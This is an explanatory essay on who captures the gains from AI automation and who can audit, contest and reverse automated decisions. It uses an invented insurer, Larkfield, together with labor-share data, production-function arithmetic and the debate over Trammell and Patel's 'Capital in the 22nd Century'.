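# Who controls AI-generated wealth and automated decisions: ownership, oversight, audit, appeal and reversal

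## Two questions: who gets the gains and who makes the decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing a letter or judging an insurance claim. As companies and governments hand more work to it, income may shift from people who earn wages to people who own machines. Decision-making may also shift from many employees and officials to the few people who design and run automated systems. These changes raise the questions of who receives the gains and who can inspect, challenge and undo the decisions. Researchers disagree about how far either shift will go.

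Both questions are easier to follow inside a single firm. Larkfield, an invented home insurer, has 3,000 employees, 600 of whom work in the claims department, where they look at photographs of flooded kitchens and decide what the company owes. Larkfield's managers replace 2,700 employees, including the whole claims department, with an AI system they rent from another company. A customer with a burst pipe now uploads photographs and gets a payment or a refusal a few minutes later, without any employee looking at the file. This is an automated decision, meaning one that software makes wholly or mainly by itself.

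### What Larkfield rents

The core of the rented system is an AI model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that takes in data and produces something from it, such as a forecast, a category or new text. Most models today learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and Larkfield's model learned from old claims. Running it takes computing power, or "compute", meaning chips, the software that manages them, and the data centers that house them.

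An AI agent uses a model and tools to pursue a goal, taking actions with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that agents differ from earlier AI because they can act on the systems they connect to. For example, a model alone can estimate that an insurance claim is worth $9,000, while an agent can also ask for the plumber's invoice, check it against the policy, send the money and close the file.

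Real insurers have begun to cut jobs and cite AI as a reason, though on a much smaller scale than Larkfield. Allianz Partners, a travel and assistance insurer with more than 22,000 employees, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs, or at most about 8% of its staff (Kahl, 2026, *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*). The insurance broker Acrisure cut 2,250 jobs in May 2026 and cited AI (Green, 2026, *AI is cutting insurance jobs*). Citing AI does not show that AI can do the work, and *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) found it unclear whether the technology was delivering what insurers expected.

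AI systems have become much more capable by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the latest update adds far longer tasks. The models' judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed tests they scored were useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that companies' own records show much shorter tasks in daily work than extrapolations from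 METR's chart suggest. Few firms run the strongest models, and Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Models that anyone can download trail the leaders by an estimated 3 to 12 months.

### Income, ownership, control and challenge

Larkfield's change raises four separate questions: who receives the income, who owns the assets, who controls the firm, and who can challenge a decision the software makes. People often use a phrase like "who benefits from AI" for all four, and then argue about different questions without realizing it.

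Economists split income between labor, the work people do for pay, and capital, the things people own and use for production, including machines, buildings, software, land and whole firms. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that goes to wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the main US series, counts all forms of pay and benefits as labor income. It now puts the labor share at about half, though DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation argue that this figure is too low.

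The same split applies within one company. Before the change, Larkfield collects $1 billion a year from customers, pays out $600 million in claims and spends $100 million on rent, electricity and other supplies. This example leaves out taxes and investment income. The remaining $300 million is income for employees, who get $240 million, and shareholders, who get $60 million, so labor's share inside Larkfield is 80%. In one possible outcome after the change, the 300 remaining employees cost $24 million, the AI supplier charges $76 million and shareholders get the other $200 million.

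| Who gets the $300 million (in millions) | Before AI | After AI | After AI, supplier raises its fee | After AI, rivals force prices down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $240 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| AI supplier | $0 | $76 | $200 | $76 |
| Shareholders | $60 | $200 | $76 | $60 |
| Customers, through lower prices | $0 | $0 | $0 | $140 |

The software is identical in the last three columns, so the difference comes entirely from bargaining power and competition. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists more factors that determine the outcome: competition, ownership, demand for labor, taxes, collective bargaining, and whether workers can influence how a firm uses the technology. Employees at Allianz Partners had some of that influence. Kahl reports that the company spent six months negotiating with its works councils, which represent staff, and offered voluntary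 departures in several countries.

A firm or a whole country can automate and still lose the gains to its AI supplier if the supplier raises its fee. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy whose AI has a foreign owner. In the baseline run, the owner's share settles near an eighth of all output. It approaches half if the owner's pricing power grows with automation and AI-run producers also displace other firms. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how strongly the price of the rented system can affect who gets the gains.

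Workers can receive a smaller share of total income and still earn more if that income grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower labor's share of income in the United States but raise average wages. Average wages can rise even if Larkfield's 2,700 former claims staff earn less than before. Their pay will depend largely on where they work next.

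Pension funds and small savers hold 85% of Larkfield's shares, and its founder holds the other 15%. Larkfield owns its offices, financial reserves and claims records. The AI supplier owns the model that now does most of Larkfield's work, and a cloud company owns the chips and rents them to the supplier. Larkfield's shares are widely held, but they don't give shareholders a stake in the model.

The majority owners don't control the firm either. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, which gives the founder about 64% of the votes. The founder picks the board, the board picks the managers, and the managers decide how strict the claims software should be. Lawyers use the term "control rights" for the legal power to decide what an asset or a firm does, as distinct from the right to its income. The pension funds and small savers together collect 85% of the dividends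 but cannot change the claims policy. The AI supplier also has power, because it can alter or withdraw the model and Larkfield has already dismissed the people who could do the work without it.

A Larkfield customer, a retired teacher, claims $18,000 for a flooded kitchen. The software rejects the claim because it classifies the damage as a slow leak, which her policy excludes. She belongs to one of the pension funds, so she indirectly owns part of Larkfield and receives a small share of its higher profits, but this doesn't get anyone to inspect her kitchen.

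### Audit, contest and reversal

The teacher and people like her could have several kinds of protection. An audit examines a system, or the organization that runs it, against a stated standard. Contesting a decision means challenging it before someone with the power to change it. Reversal means undoing a decision and, as far as possible, its effects.

Suppose Larkfield has audits but no other safeguards. Outside examiners take 2,000 closed claims, check each refusal against the policy, and find that 5% of the refusals were wrong. They send a report to the board. The report may well lead to better software next year, but the teacher's claim stays refused, and she may never learn that the examiners found her refusal was wrong.

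If Larkfield had an appeals desk but no audits, the teacher could appeal, an officer with authority to overturn refusals would look at her photographs, and she would win. Customers who did not appeal would remain unpaid. Nobody would find out that the software mistakes old water stains for slow leaks, because the officers would see only the people who complain, one at a time. The officers need the authority to overturn refusals, because if they could only explain them, the teacher would have no way to contest hers.

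Winning an appeal may not undo the harm. By the time the officer rules, eight months have passed, the teacher has borrowed money at high interest to repair the kitchen, and the refused claim is on a record that other insurers consult. A check for $18,000 reverses the refusal, but undoing its effects would also require reimbursing the interest on the loan and correcting the record.

A decision can also be reversed when the people it affects have no right to contest it. Larkfield's engineers might find the fault, and the company might then pay 400 customers whom the software had wrongly refused. Those customers would be better off, but they could not have demanded the money, and the managers could have chosen to keep quiet and pay nothing.

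### Why the two questions belong together

Whoever controls decisions can also redirect wealth. Larkfield pays about $600 million a year in claims. If a manager makes the software slightly stricter, so that it pays out 1% less, $6 million a year moves from customers to shareholders without a change in the law or an announced price rise. This transfer is unusually hard to notice because each customer sees only one refusal.

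Wealth can also buy control over decisions. The founder's dividends rise from $9 million to $30 million a year. The founder can use that money to buy more shares, or to pay for a campaign to abolish the rule that insurers must hear appeals. If the campaign succeeds, Larkfield can use stricter software with less risk, and the dividends rise again.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes the same loop at the scale of a country. She argues that as wealth becomes more concentrated, the richest find it easier to gain political influence, and people who seize control of leading companies or governments find it easier to amass wealth. She worries that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions, with nobody else able to dislodge them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has voiced a related fear about personal fortunes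 in the trillions and the political influence they would bring, according to Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Amodei stands to gain from the concentration he describes, which makes his admission more interesting, but it is still an opinion.

There are good reasons to doubt that the loop ends in extreme concentration. Hadshar herself calls the economic routes to it "quite speculative". Competition may keep strong models in many hands, and voters, courts and existing elites all have reason to resist a newcomer who threatens their position. Larkfield's founder might spend the $30 million and still lose the campaign. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and says that where the gains go is a hard economic question that depends on conditions in several markets.

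The two questions can also have opposite answers. An insurer's customers might own it in equal parts and get back every dollar its software saves through lower premiums. But if the insurer buys the same claims software, publishes nothing about it and hears no appeals, a member whose claim for a flooded kitchen is refused has no more recourse than the retired teacher had. Other members may even like the arrangement, since refusing her claim makes their insurance cheaper.

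A single family might own all of an insurer and keep all the profit, in a country with strict rules. Outside examiners test the insurer's software each year. An independent reviewer can overturn any refusal, and the insurer must then compensate the customer for any losses. The customers are well protected, but the insurer's former claims staff get none of the family's gains. Giving the public shares in the firm would help those former staff in a way that adding a second reviewer would not.

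A whole country could end up like the customer-owned insurer. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published an interview with Hadshar that includes a scenario in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what people read and believe. Hadshar accepts that people in such a country could live better than the richest people do today, but only if those in power chose to allow it.

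## Whether automation moves income from workers to owners

Larkfield's employees received 80% of the firm's income before the change and 8% afterwards. Labor's share of income in the whole economy need not fall as much, because the 2,700 people who lost their jobs may find work elsewhere and the AI supplier also pays staff. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

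### How the elasticity sets the capital share

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from given amounts of capital and labor. The version economists use most often for this question keeps the elasticity constant:

Y = A × (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A is general productivity, a is the weight of capital, and r determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r).

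Competing firms rent machines until one more would add only as much output as it costs, so every unit of capital earns what the last unit adds. Calculus gives that amount as aA^r × (Y/K)^(1 − r). Multiplying it by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

Capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Labor gets the rest, which leaves a simple ratio between the two incomes:

Capital income / labor income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K/L)^r

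More capital per worker raises the capital share when the elasticity is above 1 (r is positive), lowers it when the elasticity is below 1 (r is negative), and leaves it unchanged when the elasticity is exactly 1.

Suppose owners get 35% of an economy's income and workers get 65%, a ratio of 0.54. Capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.70, and the owners' share rises to 63%. The table shows the results for other elasticities.

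| Elasticity | New capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | +46% | +113% | −98% |
| 1 | 35% | +124% | +124% | −78% |
| 2 | 63% | +209% | +76% | −44% |
| Perfect substitutes | 84% | +315% | No change | No change |

At an elasticity of 2, labor's share drops from 65% to 37%, but the wage rises by 76% because output more than triples.

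Adding capital never lowers the average wage in this formula, but other changes can. A technology might shift weight from labor to capital while adding almost no output, as when a phone menu replaces a receptionist and serves callers no better. Market power can also lower wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* finds that a lower labor share would raise average wages, but this finding assumes competition. The paper predicts that wages will fall too if the share falls because firms collect rents, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep a resource or firm in its present use.

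### Trammell and Patel's argument

The best-known case that AI will push income toward owners is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument, in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

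In their account, labor and capital have historically been complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them was below 1. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, and carpenters earn more because they are now scarcer than hammers. An owner who saves more raises her own income but lowers the income of other owners by a larger amount. In the extreme case in the top row of the table, owners have ten times the capital and their combined income falls by almost four-fifths. This effect limited how far accumulation alone could widen inequality.

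Under full automation, production would no longer depend on workers. Trammell and Patel use the term for a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn high wages. Musicians, for example, could go on giving concerts. Labor's share of income would depend on whether people shift their spending toward human-made things as machine-made things become plentiful. If they do, labor remains a bottleneck and its share could even rise. If they don't, robots stay useful as they multiply, because adding robots no longer requires adding workers.

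In that second case, the correction stops working. Owners can keep accumulating capital without reducing their total income, and capital's share of income rises toward 100%. Income inequality rises too, because capital ownership is far more unequal than people's ability to work.

The more strongly labor and capital have complemented each other, the more AI would change by making them substitutes. There is good evidence that they have been complements. The capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, long stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries, which would be a strange coincidence if owners could easily have replaced workers. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace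 labor, at least in the United States.

They add two arguments from the history of technology. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which would be an odd priority if labor were not the bottleneck. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can do the same work, making the robots 1% better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. Second, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already reproduce itself without workers, each improvement in technology should have made growth permanently faster.

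Technology has kept raising the amount of equipment one worker can use. This has stopped the capital share from falling close to zero, as readers of the table might expect it to when capital and labor are complements. A modern farmer with a combine harvester has far more capital than a farmer with a scythe, and can use all of it.

Piketty's main evidence against the view that capital and labor are complements is one anomaly with several plausible explanations, and it does not outweigh the rest of the evidence. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output. If capital and labor were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both governments regulated capital heavily at the time, and that wartime destruction may have left plenty of workers ready to use new machines. They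 also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who corrected for depreciation and prices, left out housing, and found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions, as complementarity predicts.

The historical correction may have been mild, though. *Resolving the automation paradox* puts the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019. At that value, a tenfold rise in capital per worker would lower the capital share in the worked example only from 35% to 31%. The estimate for eleven other industrialized countries is 0.72, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. These estimates support the claim about the past, but they come from economies whose machines needed people. Whether the claim about the future holds depends on what AI will be able to do.

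### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share of income will then rise. He objects, however, that the share need not reach 100%. It could rise from 30% to 70% and stay there. That would transform the economy, but workers would still earn a substantial part of its income, and policies that depend on wages, such as wage subsidies, would still be possible.

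Albrecht sees two ways capital's share of income could reach 100%. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital could grow without limit relative to labor. He believes perfect substitution would make labor worthless, but in the production function above, perfect substitution alone does not do that. In the last row of the table, the wage is unchanged, and labor's share shrinks only because the number of machines grows. The wage would fall if machines that did the same work became cheaper than people. In either case, labor's share gets close to zero only if machines become extremely plentiful or extremely cheap.

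People invest in a new machine only if it earns enough to cover the value it loses as it ages and to pay savers a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. If the return falls below that total, people stop adding to the stock of machines and the capital share stops rising.

Extending the worked example shows where accumulation would stop. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, so that a 35% capital share means a return of 11.7% a year before depreciation. At an elasticity of 2, the return falls as machines multiply, but never below 35% of its starting level, or 4.1%. If savers require 3% and machines lose 5% of their value each year, new machines must return at least 8% before depreciation. Accumulation therefore ends when capital per worker reaches about 3.7 times its original level, and the capital share settles at 51%.

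Better technology can remove this limit. If the same inputs produced twice as much output, the return would never fall below 8.2%, however many machines there were, so it would always stay above the hurdle. Capital would then grow without limit, and its share of income would approach 100%.

Albrecht points out that fast progress also raises the hurdle, because AI hardware loses value when better hardware appears. He considers a loss of 30% a year plausible, and Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for the chips that run AI. Adding 3% for waiting gives a hurdle of 33%. The economy in the example would have to become about eight times as productive to clear that hurdle forever.

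That overstates the obstacle, because chips become obsolete when newer ones do more for the same money, so each dollar of savings buys more computing power. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that quality-adjusted prices of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 37% more hardware every year.

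Albrecht notes that limits on land and other natural resources could also stop the accumulation. This would not help workers much if machines could already do all the work, because the income would go to whoever owned the land. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for at most about 5% of income today, and think this share could stay low for a long time before solar panels and robot factories fill the available space.

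Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not imply a labor share of zero, and an economy could spend decades with a labor share between today's level and zero. Trammell and Patel's main argument still holds, because the correction they describe stops once the elasticity of substitution exceeds 1, whatever share capital finally reaches. A capital share of 70% would be enough to make inequality much worse. Neither side can settle from past data whether AI will push the elasticity above 1.

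### Why hardware could earn more than software

"Capital" in this argument covers both the AI model and the chips it runs on, though different companies often own them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates the two. In its model, physical capital, including buildings, robots and chips, needs instructions, which both people and AI software can supply. The model combines physical capital and instructions using the same kind of formula as before, and assumes an elasticity below 1 because neither is much use without the other. A second such formula combines human and AI instructions, and its elasticity depends on how capable AI becomes.

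If AI remains a tool, it needs human thinking to be useful. AI improves faster than people do, so human thinking becomes the scarce input. The share of income going to AI software rises at first, then falls toward zero, leaving nearly all income to workers and the owners of physical capital. Inequality rises for a while, then declines toward its earlier level.

Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, and workers move into the ones that still need people. At Larkfield, software might settle most claims while only a person can crawl under a kitchen floor to find the leak. The more claims the software can handle, the more the firm will pay for people who can do that work. Growiec and colleagues expect far more growth in this case than when AI is only a tool, and a longer period in which software earns a large share of income. In the end, the tasks that need people still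 limit the rest of the economy, and labor keeps a substantial share.

Under full automation, AI can replace people in every essential task, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. The software's share also falls toward zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

The software behind this change would earn little because anyone with the model can copy it in moments onto every chip able to run it, while a new chip has to be made in a factory. Once there is more software than hardware to run it on, adding a chip helps a lot more than adding another copy, which does nothing. If a rival offered Larkfield equally good claims software, the two suppliers would bid their fees down toward the cost of copying, and both would still have to pay the cloud company for scarce chips.

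The earlier arithmetic also applies here, with the roles changed. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and instructions is 0.5, and physical capital starts with 35% of income. If instructions become ten times as plentiful while the amount of physical capital stays the same, physical capital's share rises to 84%. When inputs are complements, a larger share of income goes to whichever is scarce, which was usually labor in the past but would be physical capital under full automation.

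The transition could be uneven. Software might generate a great deal of income before hardware runs short, depending on how much existing machinery AI can operate. Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could temporarily help manual workers at the expense of office workers.

The conclusion depends on software makers having to compete. The economic model omits monopoly power by design and assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. If only one company has an AI model good enough for the job, it can charge far more than the cost of copying it, as Larkfield's supplier does when it raises its fee to $200 million. Those rents could last for years, so the prediction about hardware is much more reliable for AI models with close rivals.

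### What the US figures measure

Labor's share of US income is already at a record low on the most widely quoted measure. It fell from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter it was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

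Commerce Department data give a lower figure, with employees receiving 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 that they get less than half.

The two figures differ mainly in whom they count. The Commerce figure is the pay and benefits of employees divided by all income in the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers only businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy, and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labor. *Estimating the U.S. labor share* explains that the bureau assumes self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. If a self-employed plumber makes $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work in a year when employees average $40 an hour, the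 bureau counts $80,000 as labor income and the other $10,000 as a return on the plumber's van and tools.

This assumption can produce large errors. For 17 quarters in the 1980s, the estimated labor income of the self-employed exceeded their total income, which implies that their capital was losing money. The assumption also affects the long-run trend. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (DiSalvo and York, 2026) estimates that the method counts less than a fifth of self-employment income as capital income in 1990 and about half today.

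Their larger complaint is that income not paid to labor does not all go to owners. Employees got 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter. Owners got nearly 17 cents in profits, interest and rent, and the self-employed got 6.7 cents. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents went to taxes on production and corporate profits. Excluding depreciation and those taxes, employees received 68.3% of private income, owners 22.6% and the self-employed 9.1%.

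On this measure, the labor share is close to its level in the late 1940s, so DiSalvo and York reject the claim that it is at an unprecedented low. Their numbers still show a considerable shift toward owners. Labor's share is almost 7 percentage points lower than in the 1970s, and the owners' share has risen from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends including depreciation in the labor share calculation when comparing pay with productivity, and subtracting it when asking how much of what people can consume goes to workers. The choice will matter more as AI spreads, because firms must replace chips much sooner than buildings. Heavy spending on replacements could lower the headline labor share, which includes depreciation, even if owners gained nothing that year.

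Tax law also explains some of the decline. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein reports research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other owners who work in their own firms. Changes in tax rules made it cheaper for these owners to take their earnings as profits instead of wages. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the labor share's decline to this relabeling. Bernstein thinks the rest reflects a real loss of bargaining power, and finds it unusual that the share has kept falling while unemployment is low.

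### Whether AI explains the decline

The timing counts against AI as the main cause of the shift in income from workers to owners. The labor share began its long fall in the early 2000s, and DiSalvo and York date the largest jump in the owners' share to 2020 and 2021, before companies released the current kind of AI tools. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who believes that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. His view fits the dates, but it is one economist's reading of the data and not a formal study.

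In *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the most recent part of the labor share's fall, since the pandemic, with earlier recessions and recoveries. The share jumped when the pandemic began, dropped during the recovery and then leveled off 1.6 percentage points below where it had started. It followed a similar path in recessions before 2000, but eventually rose again.

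Liberty Street Economics also examined whether the economy had shifted toward industries that spend less of their income on pay, and found that it had not shifted enough to matter. Between 2019 and 2024, payrolls shrank relative to output within industries, as they had around the previous two recessions. Liberty Street Economics found little reason to expect this decline to turn out differently from earlier ones.

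This weakens the case for AI as the cause, but it does not test AI's effect directly. Automation would also lower the share within industries, since an insurer that replaces its claims staff stays in the same industry. The stronger reason for doubt is that AI was too small a part of the economy to have had much effect by 2024. Luduvice and Pinheiro value the stock of AI capital that year at $625 billion, up from $15 billion in 2018 but less than 5% of the value of the country's structures.

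More recent figures are more compatible with automation moving income from workers to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, while total hours did not grow. Quarterly figures are volatile, and output per hour rose by a more ordinary 2.4% over the whole year. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the same year, well below the growth in productivity.

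### Jobs and pay so far

If AI were already replacing labor on a large scale, we would expect job losses across the whole economy. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr found little evidence of such losses, based on a survey of corporate executives and a study of job postings, both from March 2026. He also saw some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to get started in certain occupations.

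A widely cited 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found an effect on young workers. Luduvice and Pinheiro report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, even after the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms. The 13% is a difference between groups, not the share of those jobs that disappeared. Another 2025 study, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that firms adopting AI tended to employ more people overall, even in occupations that researchers had expected AI to displace. But growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and a firm that adopts it may take customers and jobs from rivals.

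These findings can all be true. An employer can keep its experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, which would hurt young applicants long before it changed total employment. If Larkfield had done this, its claims department would have shrunk over a decade as people retired, and nobody would have reported 2,700 layoffs.

Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI as a separate kind of capital in the production function and estimate how well it substitutes for a combination of skilled workers and their equipment. They find an elasticity of about 0.89, which means AI and skilled work have been slight complements. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%.

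An elasticity of 0.89 is close enough to 1 that a modest change in what AI can do might reverse the conclusion. The estimate also comes from a period when AI had a weight of only about 2.4% in production, and it uses hardware data through 2024. Models at that time could not do the long tasks that leading models complete in late 2026, so the estimate describes AI mostly as a tool that skilled people used.

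## Who owns AI capital and whether competition spreads its returns

If AI moves income from workers to owners, its effect on inequality depends on who the owners are. That shift would change little in a country where everyone held the same amount of stock. In the United States, the wealthiest tenth of households own 93% of the publicly traded stock that households hold.

### Income, wealth and stock

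Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two randomly chosen people divided by twice the average amount. In a country with an average income of $100,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.42, the incomes of two such people differ by $84,000 on average.

The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Stock ownership is even more unequal. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Those figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owns the same amount. Holdings vary a lot within the top 1%, so Trammell and Patel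 put the real figure well over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for US income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But different kinds of wealth would probably earn different returns, which would leave people whose main asset is a house worse off.

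Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A $300,000 house might save its owner $15,000 a year in rent, and it will provide the same shelter after automation as before. If $300,000 of stock pays $15,000 a year and automation triples the firms' profits, the stock could pay $45,000. A house can't be used to build robots or run software, and its land is rarely worth much on its own, since the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Some homes will do better, especially where the newly rich want to live, and owning a home protects people from rising rents. Still, most homeowners would gain much less than shareholders.

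### How ownership gaps could widen

Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become more unequal because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. If everyone earned the same return, saved the same fraction of it and paid the same tax rate, their wealth would grow at the same rate and relative inequality would stay the same.

Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of the income and the other 20%. After 30 years, the first has about $10 million and the second $1.8 million. Once full automation removes the correction that used to limit such gaps, fortunes would shrink mainly when heirs spent them, and family trusts can already stop heirs from spending quickly.

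Large investors earn higher returns partly because good investment research has a fixed cost. A research team that costs $1 million a year takes 0.1% of a $1 billion fund, but 20% of a $5 million one. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns increased with an endowment's size. AI could narrow this gap by making expert advice cheap, though some investments would still be closed to small savers.

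Many of those investments are in young firms that have not yet sold shares to the public. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when it was still private. People who buy shares in such a firm only after it goes public miss its earlier growth. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One explanation is that more of a firm's value now comes from secret technology, which large investors can examine before buying but small savers cannot. Small savers do get some indirect exposure, for example by owning stock in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

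Private growth also creates new fortunes. A founder who starts with little can overtake people who inherited a lot, and this has limited the dominance of old money. Trammell and Patel think founders will stop overtaking heirs this way once AI does the work of entrepreneurs, because whoever owns the AI will then own the new firm.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give another reason why large fortunes might grow faster than small ones. Until now, it has been unclear whether large pools of capital earn more than small ones, and small hedge funds sometimes beat large ones by spotting something others missed. AI makes it easier for everyone to find what is valuable in public information. If thousands of people can use AI to find the same promising battery design in published research, the profit goes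 to those who can afford to build the factory. Investors would then do best by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems direct it. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme version of this a "capital singularity", and want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies to prevent it.

This argument is theoretical, without data on returns, and it could fail in two ways. First, AI might reduce the money needed to start a business, which would help small investors. Second, pooled capital can have many owners, as in a pension fund, in which case a higher return to pooling would spread income widely, although control over the money would still be concentrated.

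### From chips to applications

Part of every fee Larkfield pays for its claims software goes to other companies. The software is an application, a product built on an AI model. The supplier that owns the model rents computing power from a cloud company, which buys chips from a designer, which pays a manufacturer to make them. Any of these firms could keep a large share of the money if its customers had no other supplier.

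The best public data on this supply chain come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates who owns and uses AI chips. The table combines its figures with Stead and Hobbs's estimates of chip market shares and a user count from *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

| Layer | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales by value (early 2026), and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
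| Cloud and data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of AI compute (end of 2025), up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Models | The five developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total (end of 2025) |
| Applications | No comparable market share, but ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users (early 2026) |

Epoch AI's cloud figure conflicts with Stead and Hobbs's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI compute. Meta has roughly 10% of the total, which leaves at most about 61% for those three companies and Oracle together. Epoch AI's figure is the better one to use because Epoch AI publishes its data and methods.

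The figure for models measures computing power because developers' sales are hard to compare. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of similar sales by Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

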